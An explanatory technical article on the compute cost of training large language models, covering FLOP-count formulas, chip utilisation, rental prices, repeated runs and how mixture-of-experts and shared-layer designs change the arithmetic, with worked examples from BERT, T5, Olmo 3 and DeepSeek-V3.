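# Why the cost of training large language models rises: FLOP counts, repeated runs and hyper-parameter search

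## What makes up a training bill

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and training is the long computation that makes its predictions good. Developers do this computation on specialised chips, which they rent or own, and the training bill is the price of the chip time. Salaries and data cost extra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field for policymakers, puts the cost of computing power, data and specialised labour for a leading system built from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The training bill depends on how much arithmetic each run takes and how many runs the developers need before they have a model worth releasing.

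A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are called weights, because each sets the strength of a connection between two units of the network. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The company Reflection built Beam, a model whose parameters anyone may download. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 501.3 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, which gives a sense of the current scale. Beam is a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which each token passes through a few of the network's many blocks, so only 23.4 billion parameters are active for each token.

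Training repeats one cycle. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives an error score, called the loss. The backward pass then works through the network in reverse to calculate how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Finally, the update shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Reflection's figures imply about 50 million tokens per update for Beam, which would mean about 470,000 updates over all of pre-training.

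Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge by training it on trillions of tokens of general text. Developers then make the model useful through post-training, in which they show it worked examples or reward its good attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive", which is fair for many models but not for Beam. Beam's reinforcement learning used 10,500 chips for four weeks, while its pre-training used 6,144 chips for about three weeks.

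### From arithmetic to chip time

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, measures speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the pair to a stock and a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (a quadrillion operations a second) for a day completes 86,400 petaFLOPs. Some papers write FLOPS for the speed and others for the amount. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, uses "TFLOPS" for trillions per second and "TFLOPs" for trillions in total.

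GPU-hours measure chip time. A GPU is the kind of chip most developers use for training, and one GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. The term also covers other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs.

The number of GPU-hours needed for a given number of FLOPs depends on the chips' speed, and no chip reaches its advertised speed in training. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of that peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training infrastructure, defines it as the observed model FLOP/s divided by the combined peak of all the chips. Much of the shortfall arises because a large model does not fit on one chip, so chips have to exchange data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that this takes 10 to 15% of the time at 64 GPUs. Also splitting the model's layers into four successive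 stages takes a further 15 to 25%, because chips at one stage sit idle while they wait for another. The guide recommends aiming for utilisation above 40%, but published runs often fall well short. Beam's pre-training reached 21% in steady operation and averaged 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

Low utilisation raises the cost of each FLOP. Pre-training EngGPT2 took about 235,000 GPU-hours at 21% of peak, which its developers convert into 5.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Post-training took about 4,000 GPU-hours and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. This is only 8% of peak, because the model spends much of post-training generating text one token at a time, in small batches, with frequent pauses for the chips to synchronise. Post-training therefore used 2.6 times as much chip time per FLOP as pre-training.

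### The formula

A run is one execution of training with one fixed configuration and one seed. The configuration consists of hyper-parameters, which are settings that the developers choose beforehand and that training does not learn. The best-known example is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each update, and another is the batch size. Beam's learning rate peaked at about 0.00076 after a warm-up of 3,547 updates, and both numbers are hyper-parameters.

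The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end in slightly different models, which makes it harder for developers to tell whether a change to the recipe helped. In its tests on small models, Reflection measured how much computation a change saved and disregarded any effect of 5% or less as possible noise from seeds and sampling.

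With these terms in place, the bill for a whole project is a sum over all its runs:

$$\text{bill} = \sum_{\text{runs}} \frac{F}{P \times U} \times p$$

Here F is the number of FLOPs in a run, P the peak FLOP/s of one chip, U the utilisation, and p the price of one chip for one second (the hourly rent divided by 3,600). The fraction gives the run's total chip time in seconds. The number of chips does not appear because doubling it would halve the time and leave the cost unchanged if U stayed the same. In practice, the extra traffic between chips usually lowers U somewhat, which raises the cost.

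Beam's pre-training provides a check on the formula, since Reflection published nearly every term. The standard approximation of six FLOPs per active parameter per token gives F = 3.3 × 10²⁴. The chips peak at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, and with utilisation at 18% the formula yields 2.3 million GPU-hours. The run actually used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Most of the gap comes from crashes, restarts, work lost since the last saved copy, and 1.7 days when the cluster did other jobs. Reflection calls the productive share of the time "goodput" and puts it at 77%. Dividing by goodput raises the estimate to 3.0 million, within 8% of the real figure. An outsider who knew only the model size, the token count and the steady utilisation of 21% would have estimated 2.0 million, missing more than a third of the hours.

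The price of chip time also varies, both with how it is measured and over time. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for the same week of October 2026: $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of actual transactions, and $3.53 as the median advertised rate. A cost estimate for the same run on the same chips could therefore be 29% higher if it used the advertised rate instead of the transaction price. Earlier in 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40% as demand surged.

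If all the runs in a project are alike, the sum collapses into a product:

$$\text{bill} = \text{cost of one run} \times \text{configurations} \times \text{seeds}$$

Three configurations with five seeds each, for example, cost fifteen times as much as a single run.

### Prices from 2020

*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020) was an early attempt to estimate this product in dollars. It came from AI21 Labs, a company that builds language models, and covered models in the style of BERT, a Google natural language processing (NLP) model that learns by filling in hidden words. The training text was 15 gigabytes from Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each model size, the paper gave the cost of a single run and of a project that tries two configurations and runs each one ten times.

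| Parameters | One run | Two configurations, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 340 million | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 billion | $80,000 | $1.6 million |

The right-hand column is the middle one times 20. Sharir and colleagues assumed this multiplier and describe it as "a somewhat modest upper bound". The single-run prices come from the company's internal data and assume cloud machines rented at list price. The researchers note that discounts, or cheaper machines that the provider may reclaim at any moment, would lower the figures, and that owning the hardware sometimes costs less. They offer the numbers only as "a general sense of the costs".

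The prices in the middle column also rise faster than model size. From 340 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the model grows 4.4-fold and the price eightfold. If the number of tokens, utilisation and rent stayed the same, the price should rise roughly in proportion to size, so at least one of them must have changed. The paper does not give enough detail to tell which.

Google's list prices provide a check on AI21's figures for the two smaller models. Google trained the 110-million-parameter BERT on 16 TPU chips and the 340-million-parameter one on 64, for four days each. According to TechTarget's *Google's Cloud TPU v2, v3 Pods accelerate ML training*, a TPU device has four chips and eight cores, so the two runs used 32 and 128 cores. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU* price list gave hourly rates of $24 for 32 linked second-generation cores and $96 for 128. At those rates, four days would cost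 about $2,300 and $9,200, within 10% of AI21's figures.

This sort of conversion is easy to get wrong. A year earlier, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, had put the smaller BERT run at $2,074 to $6,912 on the same 16 chips. Their upper figure is exactly 16 × 96 hours × $4.50. But $4.50 was the hourly price of a device with four chips in it, and 16 chips make four devices. The range appears to be four times too high, and at those rates should have been about $520 to $1,730. (Linked chips cost more per hour than separate devices, which is why the check above gives a higher number.)

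Parameter count alone does not determine the cost of a run, even for one architecture. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports an estimate of around $10,000 for training a base-size BERT on a database of chemical compounds, using eight of Nvidia's H200 chips for 6.5 days. That is fewer GPU-hours than Google's run took, about 1,250 against 1,540, but four times the cost, because the rent had risen from $1.50 per GPU-hour to about $8. The two runs are not directly comparable, since an H200 does far more arithmetic in an hour than a second-generation TPU and the data were different.

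Sharir and colleagues also used information released by Google to estimate the cost of training its 11-billion-parameter T5, one of the largest models of the day. They put a single run at "well above $1.3 million" at list price. Assuming two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of small ones, they thought the whole project might have cost $10 million. They said these figures had "substantial error bars" but believed they were roughly right.

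The single-run estimate for T5 was probably too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports Google's own measurements, which show that training T5 took 4.05 × 10²² FLOPs and used 512 third-generation TPU chips for 20 days, or about 246,000 chip-hours. Each chip averaged 45.6 trillion FLOP/s of a possible 123 trillion, a utilisation of 37%. The list price for a 32-core slice was $32 an hour, a rate also quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud*. This is $2 an hour per chip. If the same rate held for larger slices, the run cost about $490,000, less than two-fifths of the estimate. Sharir and colleagues did not publish their working for T5, so it is hard to say which term was wrong.

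In another case, the error is known to be in F, the FLOPs per run. Strubell and colleagues estimated the energy that Google used on an automated search for a better network design. They assumed that the search trained full-size models, but Google had used small ones. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reports that the estimate was 18.7 times too high, even for an organisation with average hardware and data centres. The mistake is understandable, because papers seldom describe preliminary runs in detail.

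The T5 project estimate also shows a case where the simple product does not work. Two large runs at $1.3 million each cost $2.6 million, and three cost $3.9 million. That leaves six or seven million dollars for the small runs, or between $7,000 and $37,000 each, depending on how many "hundreds" means. Because large and small runs differ so much in price, no single pair of values for configurations and seeds describes the project, and the costs of the runs have to be added up separately.

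Strubell and colleagues added up these costs for a model of their own, which labels the grammatical structure of sentences. Its development took 4,789 jobs over 172 days and cost between $103,000 and $350,000 at cloud prices. Training the model once cost $52 to $175, so the whole project cost about 2,000 times as much as one run, a hundred times the multiplier that AI21 assumed. The project's multiplier was lower than its number of jobs because most jobs were shorter than a full training run. Jobs averaged around 50 hours, against 120 for the finished model. Developers can repeat runs far less often with large models, but the final runs can still account for the smaller part of the computing time. For the Olmo 3 family, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts 1.49 million GPU-hours in final runs and 6.85 million in development.

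## Counting the FLOPs of one training run

The estimate of Beam's chip time used six FLOPs per active parameter per token. By this rule, training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes F ≈ 6ND FLOPs. The rule requires no knowledge of a model's internal design, so outsiders can apply it to any model whose size and token count are public.

### Where the six comes from

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and multiplying that list by a matrix of weights produces a new list. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one, so each weight is multiplied by one input and the product is added to a running total. That is two FLOPs per parameter per token, so the forward pass of a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token.

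The backward pass reaches each matrix with a list g, which records how a small change to each number in y would affect the loss L. From g, the program works out how the loss depends on the weights, so that the update can change them. It also works out how the loss depends on x, because the preceding layer needs that for its own calculation:

$$y = Wx \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,x^{\top} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top} g$$

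(The symbol ⊤ means that rows and columns swap places.) Each of the two backward calculations again takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. For the weight gradients, the additions sum over the tokens in the batch. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOPs per token. The forward and backward passes together take 6N FLOPs per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

The update adds a few operations per parameter, but only once per batch. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports batches of about 8 million tokens for its 32-billion-parameter model. At that size, the forward and backward passes take about 48 million FLOPs per parameter for each update, so the update's own operations are negligible.

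Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, while studying how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computation grow. Their N leaves out the embeddings, a table that holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, so including these parameters would inflate the count. They also left out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text, because it was small for most of their models, which read 1,024 tokens at a time.

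The derivation assumes that each weight is used exactly once per token, so the estimate for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, counted only active parameters.

### The terms that 6ND omits

A more exact count requires the model's dimensions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, where tokens draw information from other tokens in the same sequence, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The symbols are:

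- B, the number of sequences in a batch
- s, the number of tokens in a sequence
- l, the number of layers
- w, the width, meaning the length of the list that represents each token
- V, the number of different tokens in the vocabulary

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), a paper on Nvidia's training software, counts the forward pass for a standard design in which the feed-forward block widens each list to 4w and then narrows it again. Broken down by component, the count is:

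| Component | Forward FLOPs per batch |
|---|---|
| Attention: three matrices that prepare each token for comparison | 6Bsw² per layer |
| Attention: comparing tokens and combining the results | 4Bs²w per layer |
| Attention: output matrix | 2Bsw² per layer |
| Feed-forward block | 16Bsw² per layer |
| Output layer, which scores every possible next token | 2BswV, once |

The backward pass doubles each entry, so a full training step takes three times the total. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, write the result as a single expression:

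$$F_{\text{step}} = 72\,B\,s\,l\,w^{2}\left(1+\frac{s}{6w}+\frac{V}{12\,l\,w}\right)$$

The part outside the brackets is 6ND again, because each layer has 12w² weights, which gives N = 12lw² for all the layers, and one step processes Bs tokens. The term s/6w accounts for the FLOPs used to compare tokens with one another, and V/12lw accounts for those of the output layer. Both terms shrink as the model gets wider, while the first grows with the length of the sequences.

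The two extra terms hardly matter for large models with short sequences, but they can matter a lot for small models. *nanoLM* (2023) is a benchmark for predicting the loss of large models from small ones. Its 32-layer models range in width from 256 to 8,192, with sequences of 512 tokens and a stated vocabulary of 100,256. At the largest width, the two terms add 1% and 3% to the FLOPs from the layer weights. At the smallest, they add 33% and 102%, so the total is 2.35 times the count from the layer weights alone. Going from the smallest model to the largest therefore multiplies the layer weights by 1,024 but the FLOPs per step by only about 450.

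Including the output layer's weights in N accounts for the last term, but papers differ on whether they do this. Kaplan and colleagues and a well-known 2022 study of the same question, nicknamed Chinchilla, both used 6ND. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from N, while Chinchilla counted every parameter. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists 16 models with both counts. Kaplan and colleagues' count is 93.5% lower than the other for a model of 5 million parameters and 8.4% lower for one of 902 million.

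FLOP counts also differ in how they treat attention. A model that predicts the next token can attend only to earlier tokens, so each token attends to about half the sequence on average. The expression above counts the whole sequence. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) counts only the permitted half, and Kaplan and colleagues' figure for the attention term is also half of Nvidia's. Either choice is defensible, since software may or may not skip the other half, but it changes the FLOP count noticeably when sequences are long.

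### Recomputing activations

The expression for ∂L/∂W contains x, the input to the matrix. The chips must therefore keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, until the backward pass reaches the layer that needs them. These take up a great deal of memory. Korthikanti and colleagues estimate the requirement at

$$s\,b\,w\left(34+\frac{5as}{w}\right)\ \text{bytes per layer}$$

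where b is the number of sequences being processed at once and a is the number of attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that work in parallel. Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and 128 heads. A single sequence of 2,048 tokens would need about 208 gigabytes for activations, and the Nvidia A100 chips that the researchers used hold 80.

The parameters also take up memory. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) puts the requirement at 20 bytes per parameter, including gradients and optimiser state. For that model's 530 billion parameters, this comes to more than 10 terabytes, or the memory of over 130 A100s, not counting activations.

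The usual remedy is to store only the input to each layer and throw the rest away. When the backward pass arrives at a layer, the chips run its forward pass again to recover what they need. In the example, this cuts the stored activations from 208 gigabytes to about 2, plus some 3 gigabytes of working space for the layer in progress. In exchange, the layers run forward twice. Their cost rises from three times that of a forward pass to four times, and the 72 becomes 96:

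$$F_{\text{step}} = 96\,B\,s\,l\,w^{2}\left(1+\frac{s}{6w}+\frac{V}{16\,l\,w}\right)$$

The last term has 16 in place of 12 because the output layer does not run again. Its cost is still 6BswV, which is now a smaller fraction of a larger total. (Combining the 72 with V/16lw is an easy mistake, and understates the cost of the output layer by a quarter.)

By this count, recomputation adds up to a third to the arithmetic. In Korthikanti and colleagues' training runs, it added 30 to 40% to the time. They found most of this was avoidable, because the activations that take the most memory take relatively little work to recompute. In the example above, the comparison of tokens inside the attention block accounts for 82% of the activation memory, but repeating it would add only 1.4% to the arithmetic. They recomputed only that part and spread the remaining activations more evenly across the chips.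 On a 530-billion-parameter model using 2,240 A100s, this raised utilisation from 42.1% to 54.2%, which would cut the chip time for a given run by 22%.

Recomputation lowers utilisation because utilisation counts only the arithmetic the model needs. Calculating it from the 96 formula instead gives a figure up to a third higher for the same chips running at the same speed. The 21% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is conservative because it excludes both recomputation and the attention comparisons.

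### Recounting BERT-Base

BERT-Base, the 110-million-parameter model that AI21 estimated cost about $2,500 to train, is small enough that its training FLOPs can be counted by hand. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong et al., 2020), which presents an alternative way to train such models, reports for comparison that training BERT-Base used 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Its version of BERT-Base has 12 layers and a width of 768. It trained for a million steps on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total.

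Their appendix lists the assumptions behind the count. They count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, although many chips can perform the pair as one instruction. They assume the backward pass uses as many operations as the forward pass. They also treat an embedding lookup as a "dense" operation, which means counting it as a multiplication of the whole embedding table by a list of zeros with a single one. They chose this because real lookups are slower than their small amount of arithmetic suggests, and on some chips the full multiplication is faster.

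These assumptions reproduce the published figure. BERT's released vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and the model has to predict only the 15% of tokens that training hides from it, so the output layer runs on that share alone. In units of 10¹⁹ FLOPs:

| Component | Clark and colleagues' assumptions | Doubled backward pass, no dense lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4.95 | 7.42 |
| Embedding lookup | 1.23 | 0 |
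| Output layer | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Total | 6.36 | 7.70 |

Another number in the same paper supports this reconstruction. Clark and colleagues estimate a single forward pass over 128 tokens at 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. The layers and a dense lookup come to 2.8 × 10¹⁰, while the layers alone would take 2.2 × 10¹⁰.

The right-hand column is the better count. According to the appendix, the forward and backward passes "really are the same for matrix-multiplies", but the backward pass needs two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, as the derivation of 6ND showed. Correcting this alone would raise the total to 9.5 × 10¹⁹, while removing the dense lookup alone would lower it to 5.1 × 10¹⁹. The effects of the two assumptions partly cancel, so the published figure is only 17% below the recount.

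The 6ND rule gives 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs if N counts only the 85 million weights in the layers, and 8.7 × 10¹⁹ if it counts all 110 million parameters. Four reasonable-looking methods therefore give estimates that differ by up to 36% for the same fully specified run.

The FLOP count of Google's original run is less certain. *BERT* (2018) also describes a million steps with batches of 256 sequences, but to save time Google trained the model on sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps. If the batches stayed at 256 sequences, the run processed 43 billion tokens and took about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a third of the recount. But *BERT* also reports about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words, which fits 131 billion tokens much better than 43 billion, since 43 billion would be 13 passes. Google may have put more of the short sequences into each batch, in which case the run took about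 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Or Google may have calculated the 40 passes without accounting for the shorter sequences.

The counting method changes the inferred utilisation of Google's run by a factor of three but not its price, which depends only on chip time. A FLOP count affects a cost estimate only when somebody uses it to predict chip time, and then the utilisation figure has to come from the same counting method.

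### From FLOPs to dollars

Olmo 3 32B makes a good worked example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the tokens, the chips and the days. The model has 32 billion parameters, all of them active, and pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives

$$F = 6 \times (32\times10^{9}) \times (5.5\times10^{12}) \approx 1.06\times10^{24}$$

Ettinger and colleagues report that pre-training took about 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024. That adds up to 977,000 GPU-hours. At their assumed price of $2 an hour, pre-training cost $1.95 million. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, the same hours would cost $2.7 million.

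The utilisation follows from the chip's peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered data, cites Nvidia's figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, so

$$U = \frac{1.06\times10^{24}}{977{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (989\times10^{12})} \approx 30\%$$

This is well below the 41% that Ettinger and colleagues report, mostly because of lost time. Their 41% corresponds to 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, and at that speed 5.5 trillion tokens would take 779,000 GPU-hours. The run took a quarter longer because the 44.5 days include crashes, restarts and other engineering problems. About 80% of the chip time was therefore productive, close to Beam's 77%.

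The rest of the difference comes from the counting method. Multiplying 1,960 tokens per second by 6N gives 38% of the peak. The published 41% probably includes attention, which 6ND leaves out.

An outsider who knew the model size, the token count and the 41% would have predicted 723,000 GPU-hours and $1.45 million. Both estimates are about a quarter too low because, as with Beam, the steady-state figure excludes interruptions.

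The number of GPU-hours is also slightly uncertain. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives 1.05 million for this run, 7.5% more than the figure calculated from the number of days and chips. Using the higher figure would raise the price to $2.1 million and lower the utilisation to 28%. The paper labels the run as 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the full dataset, although training stopped at 5.5 trillion. Rounding in the number of days might explain part of the difference in GPU-hours.

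Ettinger and colleagues quote a higher price for the model, $2.75 million. They count all 1,024 chips in the cluster for all 56 days of the project, so the figure also covers later training stages and evaluation. It includes about $230,000 for the half of the cluster that pre-training did not use during its first 9.5 days. Someone who rented the whole cluster would have to pay for those chips, but a price for the run itself would not include them.

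### What the count leaves out

Two runs with the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time. One reason is memory traffic. Before a chip can multiply numbers, it has to fetch them from its memory, and afterwards it has to write the results back. *HexiSeq* (2026), a system for training on mixed types of chip, estimates the time for the parts of a layer outside attention as

$$T = \max\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{compute speed}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory speed}}\right)$$

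The time a layer takes depends on the slower of two activities, arithmetic and moving data to and from memory. *HexiSeq* estimates that the arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while the memory traffic grows only in proportion to it. If each number takes up two bytes, a layer performs about 0.9w FLOPs for every byte it moves, where w is the width. This is 230 at a width of 256 and 7,400 at a width of 8,192, so narrow models are much more likely to leave a chip idle while it waits for data.

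The type of layer also affects training time. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, trained two kinds of model with 100 million parameters each on the same 3.2 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, they should need the same compute. One took 1.7 GPU-hours and the other 2.6, which *LinMix* attributes to a fixed overhead in the second model's attention layers. With a billion parameters and 32 billion tokens, the times were 233 and 272 GPU-hours, so the gap shrank from about 50% to 17%. A test on only the small models would have overstated the gap for the larger ones.

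Communication between chips takes time but adds no FLOPs to the count. When developers split each matrix across several chips, the chips must combine their partial results four times per layer in every training step, and each chip is left with a smaller multiplication that it performs less efficiently. Giving each chip different sequences avoids some of this, but only up to a point, because very large batches can make the model worse. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* gives the example of 4,000 GPUs sharing a batch of 4,000 sequences, so that each GPU gets only one, which limits its efficiency.

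Chips can also sit idle. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, the chips that updated the model spent around 75% of their time waiting for other chips to generate text. They drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with 620 to 649 watts during pre-training. The lower draw reduces electricity use but not the cost of renting the chips.

The work a chip does for each FLOP depends on the length of the numbers. Olmo 3 used a 16-bit format throughout pre-training. Many chips perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which also halve the memory traffic, so the same FLOP count can take less time and money. However, the lower precision can make training unstable. Any calculation of utilisation has to use the chip's peak speed for the format used.

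An H100 may not be able to reach its advertised peak in practice. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its training runs averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100. That is 56% of Nvidia's figure, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that the paper considers achievable.

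## How architecture changes the FLOP count

Many designs violate the 6ND rule's assumption that every token uses every parameter exactly once. A mixture-of-experts model has parameters that most tokens do not use, a model with shared layers uses the same parameters several times per token, and attention uses FLOPs to compare tokens without using any parameters. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ tenfold or more in the FLOPs needed for a training run.

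### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward block with many small ones, called experts. A router, a small matrix, scores the experts for each token, and the token passes only through the few with the highest scores.

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training:

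$$F = 6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high.

DeepSeek's engineers published enough data to check this. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that training took 250 billion FLOPs per token on sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from 6N, and attention accounts for the difference. They also report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, at 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip counting only the permitted half of the attention comparisons, or 432 trillion counting all of them. Those speeds work out to 250 and 280 billion FLOPs per token, so half the comparisons take about 30 billion. Subtracting that from 250 billion leaves 220 billion for the weights, within 1% of 6N. Including attention, pre-training took about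 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict that DeepSeek's training would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and 2.5 million GPU-hours, below the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported.

How much a mixture of experts saves depends on the dense model it replaces (in a dense model, every parameter is active). Zhao and colleagues list 2,448 billion FLOPs per token for a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 394 billion for one with 72 billion. They describe the saving as an order of magnitude. That is right for the larger model, but the smaller one costs only 1.6 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. (The 394 billion is also less than 6N, which would be 432 billion, so the real ratio is probably a little higher.)

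Choosing the experts takes very little arithmetic compared with running them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active. In each layer, the router uses about 2.8 million weights to score 384 experts for each token. The token then passes through six of those experts and one more that all tokens share, which together hold 462 million weights. The router therefore adds 0.6% to the experts' FLOPs.

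The effect on training time is much larger. Experts sit on different chips, so the network has to carry each token's list of numbers to its experts' chips and the results back. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, without optimisation, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3. Routing and reordering the tokens add about 9% to the time of each layer even after optimisation. Chips may also sit idle when the router sends too many tokens to a few experts. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the time in a dense model with 405 billion parameters but under 50% in DeepSeek-V3.

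Chips can hide the traffic by computing on some tokens while others are in transit. *DeepSeek-V4* works out when this is possible. If h is the model's width and d the inner width of an expert, each visit by a token to an expert takes 6hd FLOPs and moves 3h bytes, so

$$\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{bytes moved}} = \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d$$

For V4-Pro, d is 3,072 and the ratio is 6,144 FLOPs per byte. Each gigabyte per second of network speed can therefore carry the traffic for 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of computing without slowing it down. Making the whole model wider does not change the ratio, because h cancels out. Making the experts narrower lowers it, because if each token used twice as many experts of half the width, the FLOPs would stay the same but the traffic would double.

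Inactive parameters also take up memory. Nvidia's engineers used a figure of 20 bytes per parameter for an earlier model. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would need 13.4 terabytes, the memory of about 170 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would need about ten chips.

Routing can also make training unstable. DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in V4's loss coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make them worse. One remedy was to choose experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. This adds about 20% to the running time, so DeepSeek set it to switch on automatically only after a jump, which kept the overall slowdown negligible.

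### Shared layers

Sharing layers has the opposite effect, reducing the number of parameters but not the FLOPs. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant of BERT that stores the weights of one layer and runs that layer 12 times. The weights take up only one layer's worth of memory, but each pass takes as many FLOPs as a separate layer would. The same is true of any "looped" model, which runs its text through one block repeatedly.

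Parameter counts can be a misleading guide to training compute, as a comparison with RoBERTa shows. *RoBERTa* (2019) kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer on larger batches. Clark and colleagues estimate that the largest ALBERT took 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs to train and RoBERTa 3.2 × 10²¹, although ALBERT has a third fewer parameters. The dimensions in the table come from *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022), and RoBERTa's training schedule comes from *MosaicBERT* (2023).

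| | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 235 million | 356 million |
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Width | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Layer weights applied to each token | 2.4 billion | 0.30 billion |
| Updates | 1.5 million | 500,000 |
| Sequences of 512 tokens per update | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Tokens processed | 3.1 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| Published FLOPs | 3.1 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²¹ |

(ALBERT's 235 million may be too high. One layer of that width has 201 million weights and the embeddings add about 4 million, which fits the 206 million in the clinical-text paper much better.)

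ALBERT processed 1.5 times as many tokens, which explains only a small part of the tenfold gap. The rest comes from the FLOPs per token. ALBERT's layers are four times as wide, so each needs 16 times as many FLOPs per token, but there are half as many layers, so the layer weights need eight times as many overall. Including attention and the embeddings reduces this ratio to 6.4 under the assumptions that Clark and colleagues used for BERT-Base. Multiplying 6.4 by 1.5 gives 9.6, close to the ratio of the published figures. With the corrected backward pass and no dense lookup, the FLOPs per token differ by a factor of 7.4 and the totals for the whole run by a factor of 11, at 4.7 × 10²² and 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

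Applying 6ND to ALBERT's stored parameters gives 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the corrected figure. The rule works only if N includes the shared layer's parameters 12 times.

Sharing layers can still save time. Lan and colleagues also trained an ALBERT with the same depth and width as BERT-large, but with 18 million parameters instead of 334 million. Its layers do the same arithmetic, yet it processed text 1.7 times as fast, in part because the chips had far fewer parameter changes to exchange. The largest ALBERT needs about 7.4 times as many FLOPs per token as BERT-large, but it took only 3.2 times as long to process the same amount of text on the same number of chips. Each chip therefore did about 2.3 times as many FLOPs per second, probably because the chips exchanged less data and the matrices were larger.

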